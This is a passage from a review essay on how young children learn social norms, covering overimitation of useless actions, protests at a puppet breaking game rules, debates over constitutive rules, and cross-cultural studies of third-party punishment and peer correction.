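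Brandl and colleagues raise the possibility that a child who protests may only be reacting to the gap between what a puppet announces and what it does. That concern applies to the daxing version but not to the other one, in which the puppet said it would ring the bells and then rang them. Some children still objected. Keupp and colleagues suggest that these children may have inferred a norm where none was indicated, a tendency they call "promiscuous normativity".

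The five-year-olds' answers to the adult's question were consistent with their objections. After both kinds of demonstration, they said more often than chance that leaving out the step was wrong and including it was correct. The three-year-olds' answers were no better than chance. The questions may have influenced the older children, since Hoehl and colleagues point out that preschoolers often change their answer when an adult asks the same thing twice. But pressure to give two different answers would not by itself explain why the five-year-olds tended to call the shorter method wrong rather than the longer one.

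Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *Over-imitation is not automatic*, then varied the children's own task. The 32 children first practised telling useful actions from "extra and silly" ones. An adult then put two loose pieces into a puzzle and demonstrated "daxing", which combined a useless action with taking a piece out from under a transparent cup. Later she told the child either to dax or just to find a puzzle piece.

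The children copied the useless action on 74 percent of trials when told to dax and on 29 percent when told to find a piece. More than half never copied it when their task was to find a piece. In 6 of the 17 cases where a child did copy it during that task, the child explained that they had in fact been daxing. If watching the adult had automatically made the children believe the action was necessary, they should have copied it about equally often for both tasks, since both required them to get a piece out from under a cup.

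In a second experiment with 30 other children, a puppet left out the useless action. Seven of the 15 children who heard it say it was going to dax objected at least once, compared with two of the 15 who heard that it wasn't going to dax but was going to collect a puzzle piece. The groups were so small that a few children behaving differently would have changed the result, but the difference is in the same direction as in the earlier study.

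Keupp and colleagues accept that these results can't settle whether the normative or the affiliative account is right. A child who wants to please an adult will do what the adult asks, so she would also respond differently to "dax" and "find a puzzle piece". They propose a test in which the two motives conflict. A child would have to perform the activity in front of a companion who always skips the useless action. A child who wanted to get on with the companion would skip it too, while one who thought the activity required it would keep it. Nielsen and Blank's results suggest that many children would follow the companion, although their experiment wasn't designed to test activities that clearly require the extra step.

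### When the step does damage

In the races that Lyons and colleagues ran, the useless step slowed the children down. In *Rational over-imitation* (2016), Keupp, Bancken and colleagues compared useless actions that had no consequences with ones that destroyed something valuable belonging to someone else. When the action was destructive, children copied it significantly less and objected less to a third party who left it out.

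When children leave out an action that would damage another person's property but still go for the reward, this counts against automatic causal encoding more directly than their explanations do. If they believed the action was necessary, they could spare the property only by giving up the reward, so they evidently think they can get it without the action. The result of the races doesn't really conflict with this. A child who wanted to do the task properly may not have minded losing a few seconds, whereas most preschoolers know that they shouldn't break other people's things.

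The damage does less to separate the other two accounts, that children copy to please the adult or to follow a convention. A child who wants to please the adult may care more about not breaking something, and a child who takes the action as a rule of a game may think a more serious rule overrides it. But children still copied the damaging action more when the adult presented it as part of a conventional activity than when she presented it as a way to get a result. We'd expect this if they were weighing a convention against the harm, although children guessing what the adult wanted might do the same.

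### Combining the explanations

Few researchers now think that a single explanation covers every case. Over and Carpenter give one of the most developed accounts that combine several. They argue that a child may copy to learn something, to be like someone, or both, and may also feel pressure from others to do things a particular way. Children copy selectively when they trust their own abilities and want to learn, but faithfully when they want to belong or when they feel watched. This helps to explain why the same child can ignore an adult's obvious mistake and then copy a useless tap.

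Over and Carpenter argue that learning norms serves both goals, because a child who learns a norm is learning how "we" do something. As evidence, they point out that children protest when members of their own group break a convention but not when outsiders do. This broader affiliative account is compatible with the normative one. Wanting to belong explains why a child cares about the group's way of doing things, and the child learns the norm as a result.

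A view with so many motives is hard to test because it can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can make it testable by saying in advance which motive should be strongest in a given situation. Keupp and colleagues begin to do this. They expect causal confusion to matter more when it is hard to see how an object works, and affiliation to matter more when the situation is mainly about getting on with someone.

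*The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'* reports an experiment in which children aged four to seven saw an inefficient and an efficient method used on a box that was either opaque or transparent. For some children, the person using the inefficient method had been taught how the box worked. Children copied more when the mechanism was hidden. They also copied more when the demonstrator had been taught, but only at ages six and seven. So the balance between the motives may shift with age, and the same explanation may not fit both four- and seven-year-olds.

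Keupp and colleagues also suggest that a single ability, seeing an action in more than one way, could lie behind these different motives. A girl blowing out the candles on her cake is putting out small fires, and she is also celebrating her birthday. Her father could put out the fires more efficiently with a wet cloth, but that would spoil the celebration. Similarly, a child who watches an adult dax can see both a method of getting a puzzle piece and a complete activity that includes a useless action. The child reproduces whichever one they take to be the task. On this account, affiliation is one reason to choose the complete activity, and ordinary causal confusion is a mistake about what getting the piece requires.

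### From copying to norms

For the study of norms, children's objections to the puppet's omissions matter more than their own copying. The objections show that after a few demonstrations by one adult, some children treat an action with no practical use as something others must do too. It is less clear what kind of requirement they have in mind. "You must do it like this" could refer to a rule of the game, or it could be advice about good technique, like a carpenter's to an apprentice. Objections made after the puppet has succeeded make the second reading less likely but don't rule it out, since a sensible method can still seem "right" to a child who has just seen a shortcut work.

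How much a child copies may also be a poor predictor of whether that child will correct others. In the second 2015 experiment, children copied useless actions on 85 percent of their own trials, and those who copied more didn't object more to the puppet's omissions. With so much copying and so few children, the experiment could easily have missed a real connection. Still, the high copying rates among Bushman children show only that they learn faithfully from demonstrations, not that they would have corrected someone who acted differently.

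A custom can also spread among people who don't all regard it as binding. Suppose an adult taps a box, one child copies the tap to please the adult, and another copies it because the first two did it. A newcomer will see three people tapping and may well conclude that this is how it's done. Overimitation could therefore keep conventions going even if only some of the copying is normative.

Many norms, however, are prohibitions. An adult can show a child how to tap a box, but cannot demonstrate the rule against hitting in the same way. A child who never sees anyone eat with their hands at a wedding cannot tell from this whether doing so is forbidden or nobody happened to think of it. To learn a prohibition by watching, children need to see what happens when someone breaks it.

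## What children's protests at broken game rules show

When a child breaks the rules of a game, someone often objects, and by the age of three other children may do so. Most of the evidence comes from daxing and similar games, in which a puppet makes a wrong move and the child can correct it or let it pass.

### The daxing experiments

For their first experiment, Rakoczy and colleagues recruited 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds from daycare centres. In three warm-up tasks, Max made practical mistakes, such as leaving out something he needed, so that the children would get to know him and see that they could step in.

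While Max was away, an adult pushed the block into the gutter with the bat and also got it there by tipping the board. In the main version, she called using the bat "daxing" and treated tipping the board as a slip. In the control version, she presented both as things you could do and named neither. The child had a turn, and then Max came back. He said he was going to dax or, in the control version, that he was going to show the child something, and then he tipped the board twice. Each child did two tasks in each version, and each task was used in the main version with some children and in the control version with others, so a general dislike of one of Max's moves couldn't explain a difference between the versions.

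The researchers then sorted the children's objections by wording. "No! It does not go like this!" counted as normative protest, because it is about the right way to act. "Take the stick!" and "No! Not in this hole!" counted as imperative protest. An order may express only a preference, so imperative protest is evidence that children are enforcing a rule only if they give more orders than in the control version.

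Three-year-olds made normative protests in a little under half of the main tasks and significantly fewer in the control tasks. Two-year-olds showed no significant difference in normative protest, but when Rakoczy and colleagues also counted orders, both age groups objected more in the main tasks. The researchers suggest that two-year-olds have the same awareness in an early form. Two-year-olds may also just lack the words to make normative protests.

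Children in the control version never learned a rule, though, so they didn't have to work out when one applied. In a second experiment, also with a game called daxing, everyone learned the rule. The child and the adult first built with blocks. Then the adult brought out a wall with holes in it and used a block that was half red and half blue as a die. A player could put a block into the wall only when blue came up. Later, Max said either that he would dax too or that he would rather build, and then built with the blocks. A new group of three-year-olds objected much more when he had said he would dax. Two-year-olds, who played without the die, did too, but they made too few normative protests to analyse.

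In *How to Dax?*, Paulus (2017) repeated the original game and a similar one called "baffing" with 82 German kindergarten children aged 3.7 to 6.8 years. The children objected in half of the trials and used normative language in just under a third. There was no control version, so these figures can't show that the children were responding to the rule. Rakoczy and colleagues had suspected that many children stay silent because they are shy, but Paulus found no significant link between protest and teachers' ratings of shyness or language. Older children protested no more than younger ones. A sample of this size could still have missed a weak link with shyness.

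### Rules that create a game

A rule that children must wear coats outside regulates something they could do anyway. The rules of chess are different, because checkmate couldn't exist without them. The philosopher John Searle calls such rules constitutive and gives them the form "X counts as Y in context C". A certain piece of wood counts as a queen in chess, and a certain piece of paper counts as money where people accept it. The wood serves as a queen only because the players treat it as one, not because of its shape or weight.

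Pushing the block with the bat counts as daxing because the adult has set up a game in which it does. This rule applies only within the game, so when Max says he would rather build, he isn't daxing badly. Rakoczy and colleagues admit that their first game is closer to pool than to chess, since getting a block into a gutter is also a practical goal. The game with the die is more purely conventional.

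### The same act in a different setting

If children understand the "in context C" part, they should stop objecting when the context changes, even if nobody points out the change. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, using location to mark the context. Familiar objects had their ordinary use at one location and a special function in a game at another. Someone then used the objects in the ordinary way at one of the two locations, which was a mistake only at the game location. Three-year-olds objected more there, with remarks like "No cleaning at the table".

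A study of pretend play found a similar result. In *Normativity and context in young children's pretend play*, Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009) had an adult and a three-year-old draw with a pen and then pretend that it was a toothbrush. A puppet named Max then came back and drew with the pen. The children intervened in 44 percent of trials when Max had said he would play the toothbrush game, but in 2 percent when he had said he didn't like that game and would prefer to draw.

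In a second experiment, Wyman and colleagues set up a different pretend game at each of two tables. At Bob the Builder's house, where players wore helmets, a yellow stick was a toothbrush. At the zoo, where they wore animal-keepers' caps, the same stick was a carrot. A puppet named Lola put on one of the hats, went to the matching table and used the stick to brush teeth. The children intervened in 40 percent of trials when she brushed a zoo animal's teeth and in 13 percent when she brushed the teeth of Bob's dog. These figures include orders and pointed descriptions as well as explicit protests, so we can't compare them directly with the rates for daxing. But the contrast within each experiment is large, and in the second one the children judged which rule applied partly by the table and the hat.

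### From protest to norms

Rakoczy and Schmidt, in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, hold that a proper grasp of a norm shows itself when someone enforces on others the same norm that they follow themselves. Spelled out, the argument from these experiments goes roughly like this:

1. Children object to an act when it breaks a rule of the game, and much less often when the same act breaks no rule.
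2. So what they object to is the breaking of the rule.
3. It costs them nothing, so they aren't defending their own interests.
4. A child who had only expected the puppet to act differently would be surprised, but wouldn't correct it.
5. So a child who corrects the puppet thinks that it ought to follow the rule.

The experiments support the starting point well. The children most likely lose nothing, although a child who wants to go on playing might feel that Max is spoiling the game.

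The claim that children object to the rule-breaking itself is less certain. When Max broke the rule of daxing, he also went against what the adult had shown, looked as though he couldn't play, and didn't do what he had announced. Brandl and colleagues argue that any of these could have prompted the protest.

Surprise and correction may also be hard to tell apart in children's protests. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that an unexpected move might simply feel unpleasant to children, and that they might say "No!" or "must" because they have learned that such words change what other people do.

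### Other reasons to object

Brandl and colleagues tested how children react to a mismatch between words and actions by acting out short scenes with toy figures at a model pedestrian crossing. Almost all of the 37 children, aged three to five, knew the rule about red lights. A figure announced that it was going to cross the road. When it crossed on red, only five children said anything, and only one of them said that it wasn't allowed. When the light was green but the figure turned round and crossed the yard instead, 15 children spoke up, six of them in normative terms, such as "Wrong! You have to cross the street!"

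Nobody has to cross a street just because the light is green, yet these six children used the language of obligation about a figure that had merely done something other than what it said. They may have thought that people ought to do what they say. Either way, normative wording alone doesn't show that a child is enforcing the rule the researchers had in mind.

The children's silence at the red light is harder to interpret. The story format alone doesn't explain it, because 15 of 32 children made normative protests when Brandl and colleagues acted out the original daxing game with miniature figures, which is close to the original rate. But this version kept the mismatch, and children may also be quicker to comment on something puzzling than on a familiar misdeed.

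A mismatch between what someone says she will do and what she does probably adds to children's protest, but children also protest without one. Lola said which table she would play at, but not what she would do there. Brandl and colleagues accept that there is no mismatch in this experiment or in the 2009 one with two locations.

Adult authority is harder to rule out as an explanation. An adult introduced the rule in all these games, so children who correct the puppet may be acting on that adult's behalf. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing study, many children looked to the experimenter first and started to step in when they got no response. This could also explain why two-year-olds protest less, since they may not feel ready to do an adult's job.

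None of the controls in these studies removes the adult's authority, but they do narrow down what the children could be inferring from it. In both versions of the toothbrush game, the adult told Max what game they were playing and that the pen was their toothbrush. If the children had thought he had to go along with her, they should have objected when he refused to play, but they almost never did. They seem to have thought she was setting rules for anyone who joined the game.

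A child who thinks others should follow a rule because an adult said so already has a normative expectation. It is unclear whether children think the rule could bind people without an adult to back it. Piaget thought that small children saw rules as commands from authority, and the protest experiments don't settle whether he was right about three-year-olds.

Children may also correct Max because they think he needs help. The warm-up tasks encourage this by having him get simple things wrong. Brandl and colleagues point to a 2013 study by Tunçgenç, Hohenberger and Rakoczy with Turkish two- and three-year-olds. In one version, a puppet with its hands tied tried to put the bat together, said it couldn't hold the stick, then tipped the board and announced that it had daxed. Children offered more help than when the puppet could have used the bat but didn't. But they made no fewer normative protests,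 even though they could see that the puppet couldn't use the bat.

So a child who says "you're doing it wrong" doesn't always mean "you're misbehaving". Some of the children may have been objecting to the puppet's false claim that it had daxed, which would be the mismatch problem again.

Other results are hard to explain as help. In a 2012 study by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, three-year-olds corrected a puppet's practical mistakes equally often whether it belonged to their own group or another, but they corrected its mistakes in a game more often when it belonged to their own group. If the protests were offers of help, we'd expect the same pattern for both kinds of mistake. In a later study by the same researchers, one puppet wrongly objected to something a second puppet was entitled to do. Children defended the second puppet, saying things like "Yes, you may play with it", even though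 it had made no mistake that they could help it correct.

Brandl and colleagues checked eleven papers against all three alternatives and found that only two avoided them all. In one, a puppet took things and threw them away, and children protested when the things belonged to the child or somebody else, but not when they belonged to the puppet. In the other, more three-year-olds protested when a puppet tore up an absent puppet's drawing than when it tore up a blank sheet. These are good evidence that three-year-olds object on other people's behalf. But both involve a victim, so they can't show that children think of game rules in the same way.

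### Two children with different rules

In one study, children argued about rules with no puppet to correct and no adult in the room. Köymen, Lieven and colleagues, in *Children's Norm Enforcement in Their Interactions With Peers*, studied 24 pairs of three-year-old friends and 24 pairs of five-year-old friends. The children sorted objects such as yellow and green magnets shaped like hedgehogs and birds. Each child had first learned the game alone with an adult. In some pairs, one child had learned to sort by colour and the other by shape, and neither knew what the other had learned. In the other pairs, both children had learned both rules, so they only had to agree on which to use.

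Pairs of children who had learned conflicting rules had more disputes in normative language, as we'd expect if they were enforcing what they had learned. But three-year-olds also had such disputes when both children knew both rules and nobody had broken any. Perhaps they couldn't set aside the rule they had in mind when their friend was following the other one.

Two three-year-olds, Pete and Andre, kept telling each other where the magnets went and never agreed. Andre said that "he" had told him the green ones went there, presumably meaning the experimenter. Rafael and Roger, who were five, had the same conflict, but Rafael soon said Roger was right and proposed playing Roger's way first. Across all the pairs, three-year-olds took somewhat longer to agree, but the difference was not statistically significant.

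These disputes can't depend on a mismatch between what a player announced and what the player did, because the children didn't have to announce their moves. There was also no clumsy puppet to help, although a child may well have thought that a friend had misunderstood the game. Adult authority remains a possible explanation, since both children had learned their rules from an adult and Andre appealed to one.

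In 91 percent of their normative protests, three-year-olds made a thing or an action the subject of the sentence, as in "It goes here". They seldom said "You must put it here". Köymen and colleagues think that children this young present a rule as a fact about the game that nobody can change. The adult who taught them the game had used sentences like "All the green ones go here", so they may partly have been repeating her. But five-year-olds heard the same instructions and varied their wording more.

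### Is a broken game rule a broken norm?

Even if children are enforcing the rule of the game, that rule may not be a social norm. Brinck (2015) argues in *Understanding social norms and constitutive rules* that constitutive rules don't tell anyone what they ought to do. The rules of soccer, for example, define a goal but don't oblige a player to score one.

Brinck illustrates this with a schoolteacher. If a man's diploma turns out to be forged, he no longer counts as a teacher, and his appointment has "misfired". If he is qualified but hits the children, he is still a teacher and has abused his position. Only the man who hits children has broken a norm for teachers. Similarly, a soccer player who announces that he will score and then sits down behind the ball hasn't scored, while one who pushes the goalkeeper over while trying to score has committed a foul.

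Brinck thinks Max is like the player who sits down. Tipping the board doesn't count even as bad daxing. A child who says "It does not go like this!" is telling him what daxing is, as she might tell him that an animal he has called a dog is a cat. On this view, children correct members of their own group more because those are the people they are playing with, and the game can't go on unless everyone knows what it is. Brinck adds that in the videos the children start by trying to help, and get angry only when Max keeps ignoring them.

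Brinck also takes the disputes over sorting as support, arguing that three-year-olds who say "It goes here" are describing the game, and that they come to understand obligation later, by about seven. The results of Köymen and colleagues don't fit this very well. When they ran a harder version of the games with five- and seven-year-olds, both groups used a thing or an action as the subject in 76 percent of their normative protests, and the two ages didn't differ on any measure. If such sentences were only descriptions, most of the seven-year-olds' protests would be descriptions too. Adults also use such sentences to give orders, as when a parent sees shoes all over the hall and says "Shoes go by the door."

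Some evidence also suggests that three-year-olds can tell a wrong description from a wrong act. In an experiment that Rakoczy and Schmidt summarise, a speaker either said that a listener was doing something or told the listener to do it, and the listener did something else. Children corrected the speaker for the false statement and the listener for ignoring the order. So the children who corrected Max could have told him that he was using the wrong word. Some said things like "That's not how daxing goes", which could be a correction of his word or his act, but others told him what he had to do.

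As Brandl and colleagues point out, some children physically stop the puppet, Max, from tipping the board, which they wouldn't need to do if they only wanted to explain a word. But Brinck is right that the experiments don't show whether children think Max has done anything blameworthy.

Brinck proposes testing this by having the puppet make the correct move improperly, for example violently or in a way that scares the other players. This probably wouldn't settle the question, because a child who objected might only be applying a general rule against hurting or frightening people. A better test might be a foul specific to the game, such as using the bat out of turn.

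The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, which Brandl and colleagues discuss, is even stricter: people follow a norm partly because they believe that others expect them to. A child could think that Max should use the bat without knowing what other people expect of him. Brandl and colleagues accept that this definition may be too strict, since children might have normative expectations before they can reason about other people's. The protests are therefore fairly good evidence that three-year-olds think there is something Max ought to do, but much weaker evidence that they see the standard as shared.

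Brandl and colleagues suggest looking for signs that come before any protest. They imagine a girl whose mother comes to turn off the light before her eight o'clock bedtime. The girl points at the clock. She is appealing to a rule that binds her mother too. A child who saw rules only as adults' commands would have no reason to do this. In a game, researchers could promise a sweet for each correct move and then withhold it. A child who repeated the move to show that it was correct would be claiming something she was owed.

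### Do children take puppets seriously?

A puppet can make the same mistake identically every time, which is hard to get a four-year-old to do. But puppets have no beliefs or obligations, and Packer and Moreno-Dulcey (2022), in *Theory of puppets?*, argue that using them frames the task as pretence. A child who corrects the puppet may just be playing along, in which case her protest is weak evidence of how she would treat a person.

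Wellman and Yu (2022), in *Theory of puppets or theory of mind?*, reply that children accept the puppet as standing for a person, which is how the experimenter presents it, rather than pretending that it is one. Rakoczy, in *Puppet studies present clear and distinct windows into the child's mind*, similarly argues that puppets are no different in kind from other symbolic props. After reviewing both sides, Revencu and Csibra (2024), in *Puppets as symbols in early development*, conclude that using symbols doesn't make an experiment invalid, but researchers still need to explain how children interpret them.

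The most direct evidence comes from *Simulating peers* (2023), a study of 144 German children aged three and a half to four and a half. The children thought puppets had less of a mind than other children or adults. Yet their responses on measures of norms, helpfulness and understanding of other minds varied little with the kind of partner.

Copying is slightly more sensitive to whether children are watching a person or a puppet. In *Children over‐imitate adults and peers more than puppets*, Stengelin, Ball and colleagues (2023) found that 72 children aged four to six copied useless steps somewhat more often from people than from puppets. This matters less for the protest experiments, where an adult usually demonstrates the game and the puppet only gets it wrong. No puppet was present when the three-year-olds argued over hedgehogs and birds.

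## From protest to punishment: enforcement across societies and its effects

A child who tells Max that he is daxing wrong is only protesting, but enforcement often goes further. Vaish and colleagues (2016) summarise research in which children aged three to five protested against wrongdoers, punished them, avoided helping them, and gave them less when sharing.

Children can also tattle, which leaves any sanction to someone with more power. Kim, Decety and colleagues (2021), in *Neural computations in children’s third-party interventions*, observed 46 preschoolers who saw an adult do something wrong while a research assistant was away. Sixteen protested to the adult, but 26 told the assistant afterwards. Twelve of those 26 had said nothing at the time, though nine of the twelve had looked uneasy or angry. So a child who stays silent in a protest experiment may still think something is wrong,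 particularly if the offender is an adult.

Punishment imposes a loss on the offender. When a victim punishes, revenge or self-protection is often enough to explain why. Third-party punishment, in which an onlooker punishes the offender, is harder to explain by these motives, so many researchers see it as better evidence that the punisher cares about the norm.

Chimpanzees seem to punish mainly on their own behalf. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes an experiment by Riedl and colleagues (2012) in which a chimpanzee could collapse a tray of food so that a thief lost what it had taken. Chimpanzees did this when the thief had taken their food, but not when it had taken another chimpanzee's. They knew how to punish and were willing to, so they apparently lacked a reason to do it for others.

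Third-party punishment may not be unique to humans. Researchers have reported "policing" among chimpanzees, where an uninvolved animal steps into a fight, and *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model* describes behavior resembling third-party punishment in rats. But an animal that breaks up a fight may only want to stop the noise, not to punish the fighters.

### Punishing dolls

Few experiments have let small children punish a real person, partly for ethical reasons. Kenward and Östh (2012) report in *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* that the ethics board in Uppsala, Sweden, rejected their two proposals for such an experiment, so they used dolls instead.

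Thirty-two four-year-olds watched two experimenters act out stories in which two child dolls played peacefully until one insulted and attacked the other. Of the two adult dolls who saw everything, one did nothing and the other announced a punishment of no sweets and no television, for the attacker in half of the stories and for the victim in the other half. The experimenters then told the story again and let the child decide what the adult did.

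When the adult doll had punished the attacker, children punished or scolded the attacker in 34 percent of trials and never the victim. When the adult doll had punished the victim, they punished or scolded the attacker in 22 percent of trials and the victim in 14 percent. Seven of the 32 children punished the victim at least once, always after the adult doll had done so.

Some children copied an unjust punishment, which is unsurprising given how readily children copy useless taps. Kenward and Östh were more struck by how often the children changed the story, and concluded that four-year-olds' tendency to punish wrongdoers is stronger than their tendency to copy adults. The gap between 22 and 14 percent is weak evidence for that conclusion. Still, the children who punished the attacker in these stories went against what an adult in the room had just shown them.

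Kenward and Östh think the children believed, at least in part, that the attacker deserved punishment. But the children were playing a grown-up, and may have been doing what grown-ups usually do. Some of their punishments, such as sending the doll home to bed, weren't in the demonstration and presumably came from their own experience. Half of the children never punished or scolded anyone, and perhaps fewer of the others would have if they hadn't just seen an adult doll punish somebody. *Five-year-olds punish antisocial adults* (Kenward and Östh, 2015) reports that slightly older children punish adults too, so the target needn't be a child doll.

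Even infants may have some wish to see wrongdoers suffer. Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, tested 120 eight-month-olds in five experiments with a screen that tracked their gaze. When an infant looked steadily at a figure, a stone fell and crushed it. Infants came to look more at a figure that had behaved antisocially. Calling this punishment assumes that they understood that their gaze brought down the stone, which is a strong assumption to make about eight-month-olds.

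### Paying to punish

Children lose nothing by scolding a doll, so other experiments test whether they care enough about punishing to give something up for it. McAuliffe, Jordan and Warneken (2015), in *Costly third-party punishment in young children*, asked five- and six-year-olds to accept or reject an absent child's proposal for sharing things with another child. Six-year-olds rejected unfair proposals more often than fair ones, but five-year-olds didn't. Children also rejected fewer proposals when they had to give something up to do so.

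Costly punishment can appear earlier in other tasks. Yudkin, Van Bavel and Rhodes (2018), in *Young Children Police Group Members at Personal Cost*, found it in three- and four-year-olds, using a more natural situation. Kim and colleagues describe young children who closed a slide to keep a badly behaved child off it, even though they knew they would miss their own turn. A misdeed followed by a closed slide is probably easier for a three-year-old to understand than a proposal about dividing rewards.

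In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) tested 603 children aged 4 to 14. Most lived in Berlin, Phoenix, La Plata in Argentina or Pune in India. The rest were Shuar children in Ecuador and Wichí children in Argentina. Each participant heard about another child who had chosen between two trays. One tray gave the chooser and a recipient one token each, and the other gave the chooser two and the recipient none. The participant had three tokens to exchange later for small rewards. They could give up one of these to make the chooser lose one.

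Before deciding, the children watched a video in which a local adult talked about the choices. In one version, the adult said that the selfish choice was wrong and that it was good to punish it. In another, the adult said the same about the equal choice. In a neutral version, the adult said that both choices were OK and that punishing either was OK.

After the neutral video, children in the four cities reliably punished selfish choosers more than generous ones by age nine or ten. The Shuar and Wichí children showed a similar trend, but only 32 Shuar and 61 Wichí children took part across all three videos, so we can't conclude much about them.

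The video that recommended punishing selfishness strengthened children's bias against selfish choosers in La Plata, Phoenix and Pune, and this effect appeared by about the same age in all three. The video that recommended punishing generosity had no reliable effect on this bias in any society, even though the children had correctly answered a question about its message. House and colleagues suggest that children judge a new norm in light of what they already believe. This might also explain why neither video had an effect in Berlin, if children there were already sure that selfishness deserves punishment, but the study didn't measure how sure they were.

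In all six societies, very similar videos about sharing changed how much the same children shared. So children may accept adult guidance on how to share before they accept it on whom to punish.

McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025), in *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, left out the instructions about punishment. They tested 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. Each child considered twelve divisions of six rewards between two absent children. In half of the divisions, the divider had given away three rewards, and in the other half the divider had kept all six. The participant could let the division stand or cancel it so that neither child got anything. Some participants had to give up one of their own rewards each time they cancelled, while others could cancel without giving up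 any.

Children in all six countries cancelled selfish divisions more often than equal ones. Having to pay made them cancel less in Canada and the United States, but had no detectable effect in India, Peru or Vanuatu. In Uganda, children cancelled selfish divisions more often when they had to pay. McAuliffe and colleagues speculate that people there may think outsiders should have something at stake before they interfere. Within Vanuatu, children in urban Efate often cancelled selfish divisions, while children in rural Tanna rarely cancelled any division.

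But a child could produce these results without wanting to punish anyone. Cancelling a selfish division left both children with nothing, which is an equal outcome, whereas cancelling an equal division took three rewards from a recipient who had done nothing wrong. In House and colleagues' game, taking a token from a selfish chooser narrowed the gap between the two children, while taking one from a generous chooser opened a gap. A child who only wants equal shares would therefore make the same choices as one who thinks selfish people deserve to lose something. McAuliffe and colleagues cite research suggesting that as American children get older, they increasingly adjust how much they take away to even out the shares.

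It is also unclear how much third parties punish outside such games. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* describes a study of 444 transgressions among the Mentawai of Indonesia, in which Singh and Garfield found that third parties often mediated but found no evidence that they punished offenders. In 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, third parties played important roles, but mainly in restoring relationships.

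### Correcting a peer in eight societies

Most of the protest experiments tested middle-class children in Europe and North America with a puppet that broke the rules. *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) replaced the puppet with another child and tested 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Three groups lived in the cities of Leipzig, La Plata and Pune, and five were rural: the Haiǁom in Namibia, the Kikuyu and the Samburu in Kenya, the Quechua in Bolivia and the Wichí in Argentina.

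The game was much like the one with the hedgehog and bird magnets. Half of the children learned to sort sixteen red or blue blocks by shape and half by colour. They all learned from a video in which a man speaking their language said things like "This is how you play this game". The children then practised with a partner.

On another day, one child watched while another played. Each child first had a partner who had learned the same rule, then a new partner who had learned the other rule. Neither child in the new pairs knew that their rules differed, so the player seemed to the observer to be getting the game wrong, even though the player was following the rule taught in the video.

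Observers intervened about three and a half times as often when the rules conflicted as when they matched. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.3 to 5.4 times, so the direction of the effect is clear, though its size is rather uncertain. In every society, observers intervened more on average when the rules conflicted. The conflict always came later, so some children may have intervened more because they had become comfortable with the situation. This probably explains little of the difference, since earlier experiments that avoided the problem also found more protest when someone broke a rule.

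Haiǁom children intervened most under conflict and Leipzig children least, with the other six groups fairly close together. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected nearly the opposite, because people in large communities can rely less on knowing each other's reputations, and some research has found more third-party punishment among adults there. The Haiǁom also lived by hunting and gathering until recently, and such groups tend to be egalitarian and tolerant of children who disobey. But Haiǁom children spend much of their time in rough play without adults around, which is much like being left to sort blocks with another child. German adults are less likely than Indian or Argentinian adults to think it appropriate to confront someone who breaks a norm, and children in Leipzig may already have picked this up.

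The societies also differed in how children intervened. Children in the rural groups clearly preferred orders, such as "No, don't do it," to statements of the rule, such as "You should put red on red." City children used both about equally often. Children in all the societies also pointed, shook their heads or moved the blocks themselves, but they rarely touched the other child. Haiǁom children used these nonverbal methods much more than words.

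Researchers who measured children's grasp of norms only by counting explicit statements of a rule would wrongly conclude that rural children cared less about the game. These children intervened at least as often, but mostly in other ways. Their orders probably expressed more than personal preference, because the same children interfered much less with players who sorted the way they themselves did.

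### Does enforcement change what others do?

If correction teaches norms, players who were corrected more often should have been more likely to change how they sorted. Of the 188 players whose rule conflicted with the observer's, 20 switched to the observer's rule. Observers intervened an average of 22 times in the pairs where the player switched and 9 times in the other pairs. Each additional intervention was associated with a 15 percent higher likelihood of switching.

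This is a correlation, because Kanngiesser and colleagues didn't decide which players would get more correction. A player who is unsure of the rule may keep glancing at the observer, which may prompt the observer to step in, and the player may then switch out of doubt rather than because of anything the observer does. Confident observers may also both intervene more and seem more likely to be right. To find out whether the interventions themselves made the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign players to be corrected often or rarely.

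A player who switches may not have learned a norm either. Some observers moved the blocks, and giving in can be easier than continuing to put them back. Nearly nine in ten players stuck to their own rule, which is reasonable, since an adult had told them this was how the game went and one other child's objection is weak evidence against that. Correction might work better on a newcomer who doesn't have a rule yet.

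Experimental evidence suggests that punishment can change behaviour. McAuliffe and colleagues cite *Third-party punishment promotes fairness in children* (Martin, Martin and McAuliffe, 2021) for the finding that children became more likely to share equally after a third party punished them for sharing unequally. Martin and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations. The child may learn directly from the loss that the behaviour was wrong, or may start to worry about their reputation. A child could also share equally just to avoid another loss, without coming to think that unequal sharing is wrong.

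Onlookers may also learn from punishment, including prohibitions that copying can't teach them. In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Albert Bandura showed children a film of someone attacking an inflatable doll. Children who saw the attacker punished afterwards copied the attack less than children who saw the attacker rewarded or saw no consequences. When Bandura then offered all the children rewards for reproducing what they had seen, the difference disappeared. So seeing the punishment had made children less willing to copy the attack, although they remembered it just as well. They may have concluded that attacking the doll was wrong, or only that it would get them into trouble.

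Children also learn how to punish by watching. Salali and colleagues (2015) report that children aged three to eight imitated someone who gave something up in order to punish. But the doll stories suggest that seeing someone punished doesn't automatically convince a child that the person did wrong. Many four-year-olds who saw an adult doll punish the victim of an attack punished the attacker instead. These children had their own view about hitting, whereas a child with no view about whether blocks should be sorted by colour or shape has less reason to question a sanction. Punishment and correction may therefore teach arbitrary conventions more easily than they change moral judgments.

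### Why children enforce

A child who corrects another might want to teach them, uphold the rule, please an adult, or look good. Kanngiesser and colleagues searched the observers' remarks for mentions of rewards, punishment, authority or the player's ignorance, but these were too rare to analyse. Children seldom complained to the experimenter, so they weren't obviously trying to get an adult to act, though they may still have been thinking of the man in the video.

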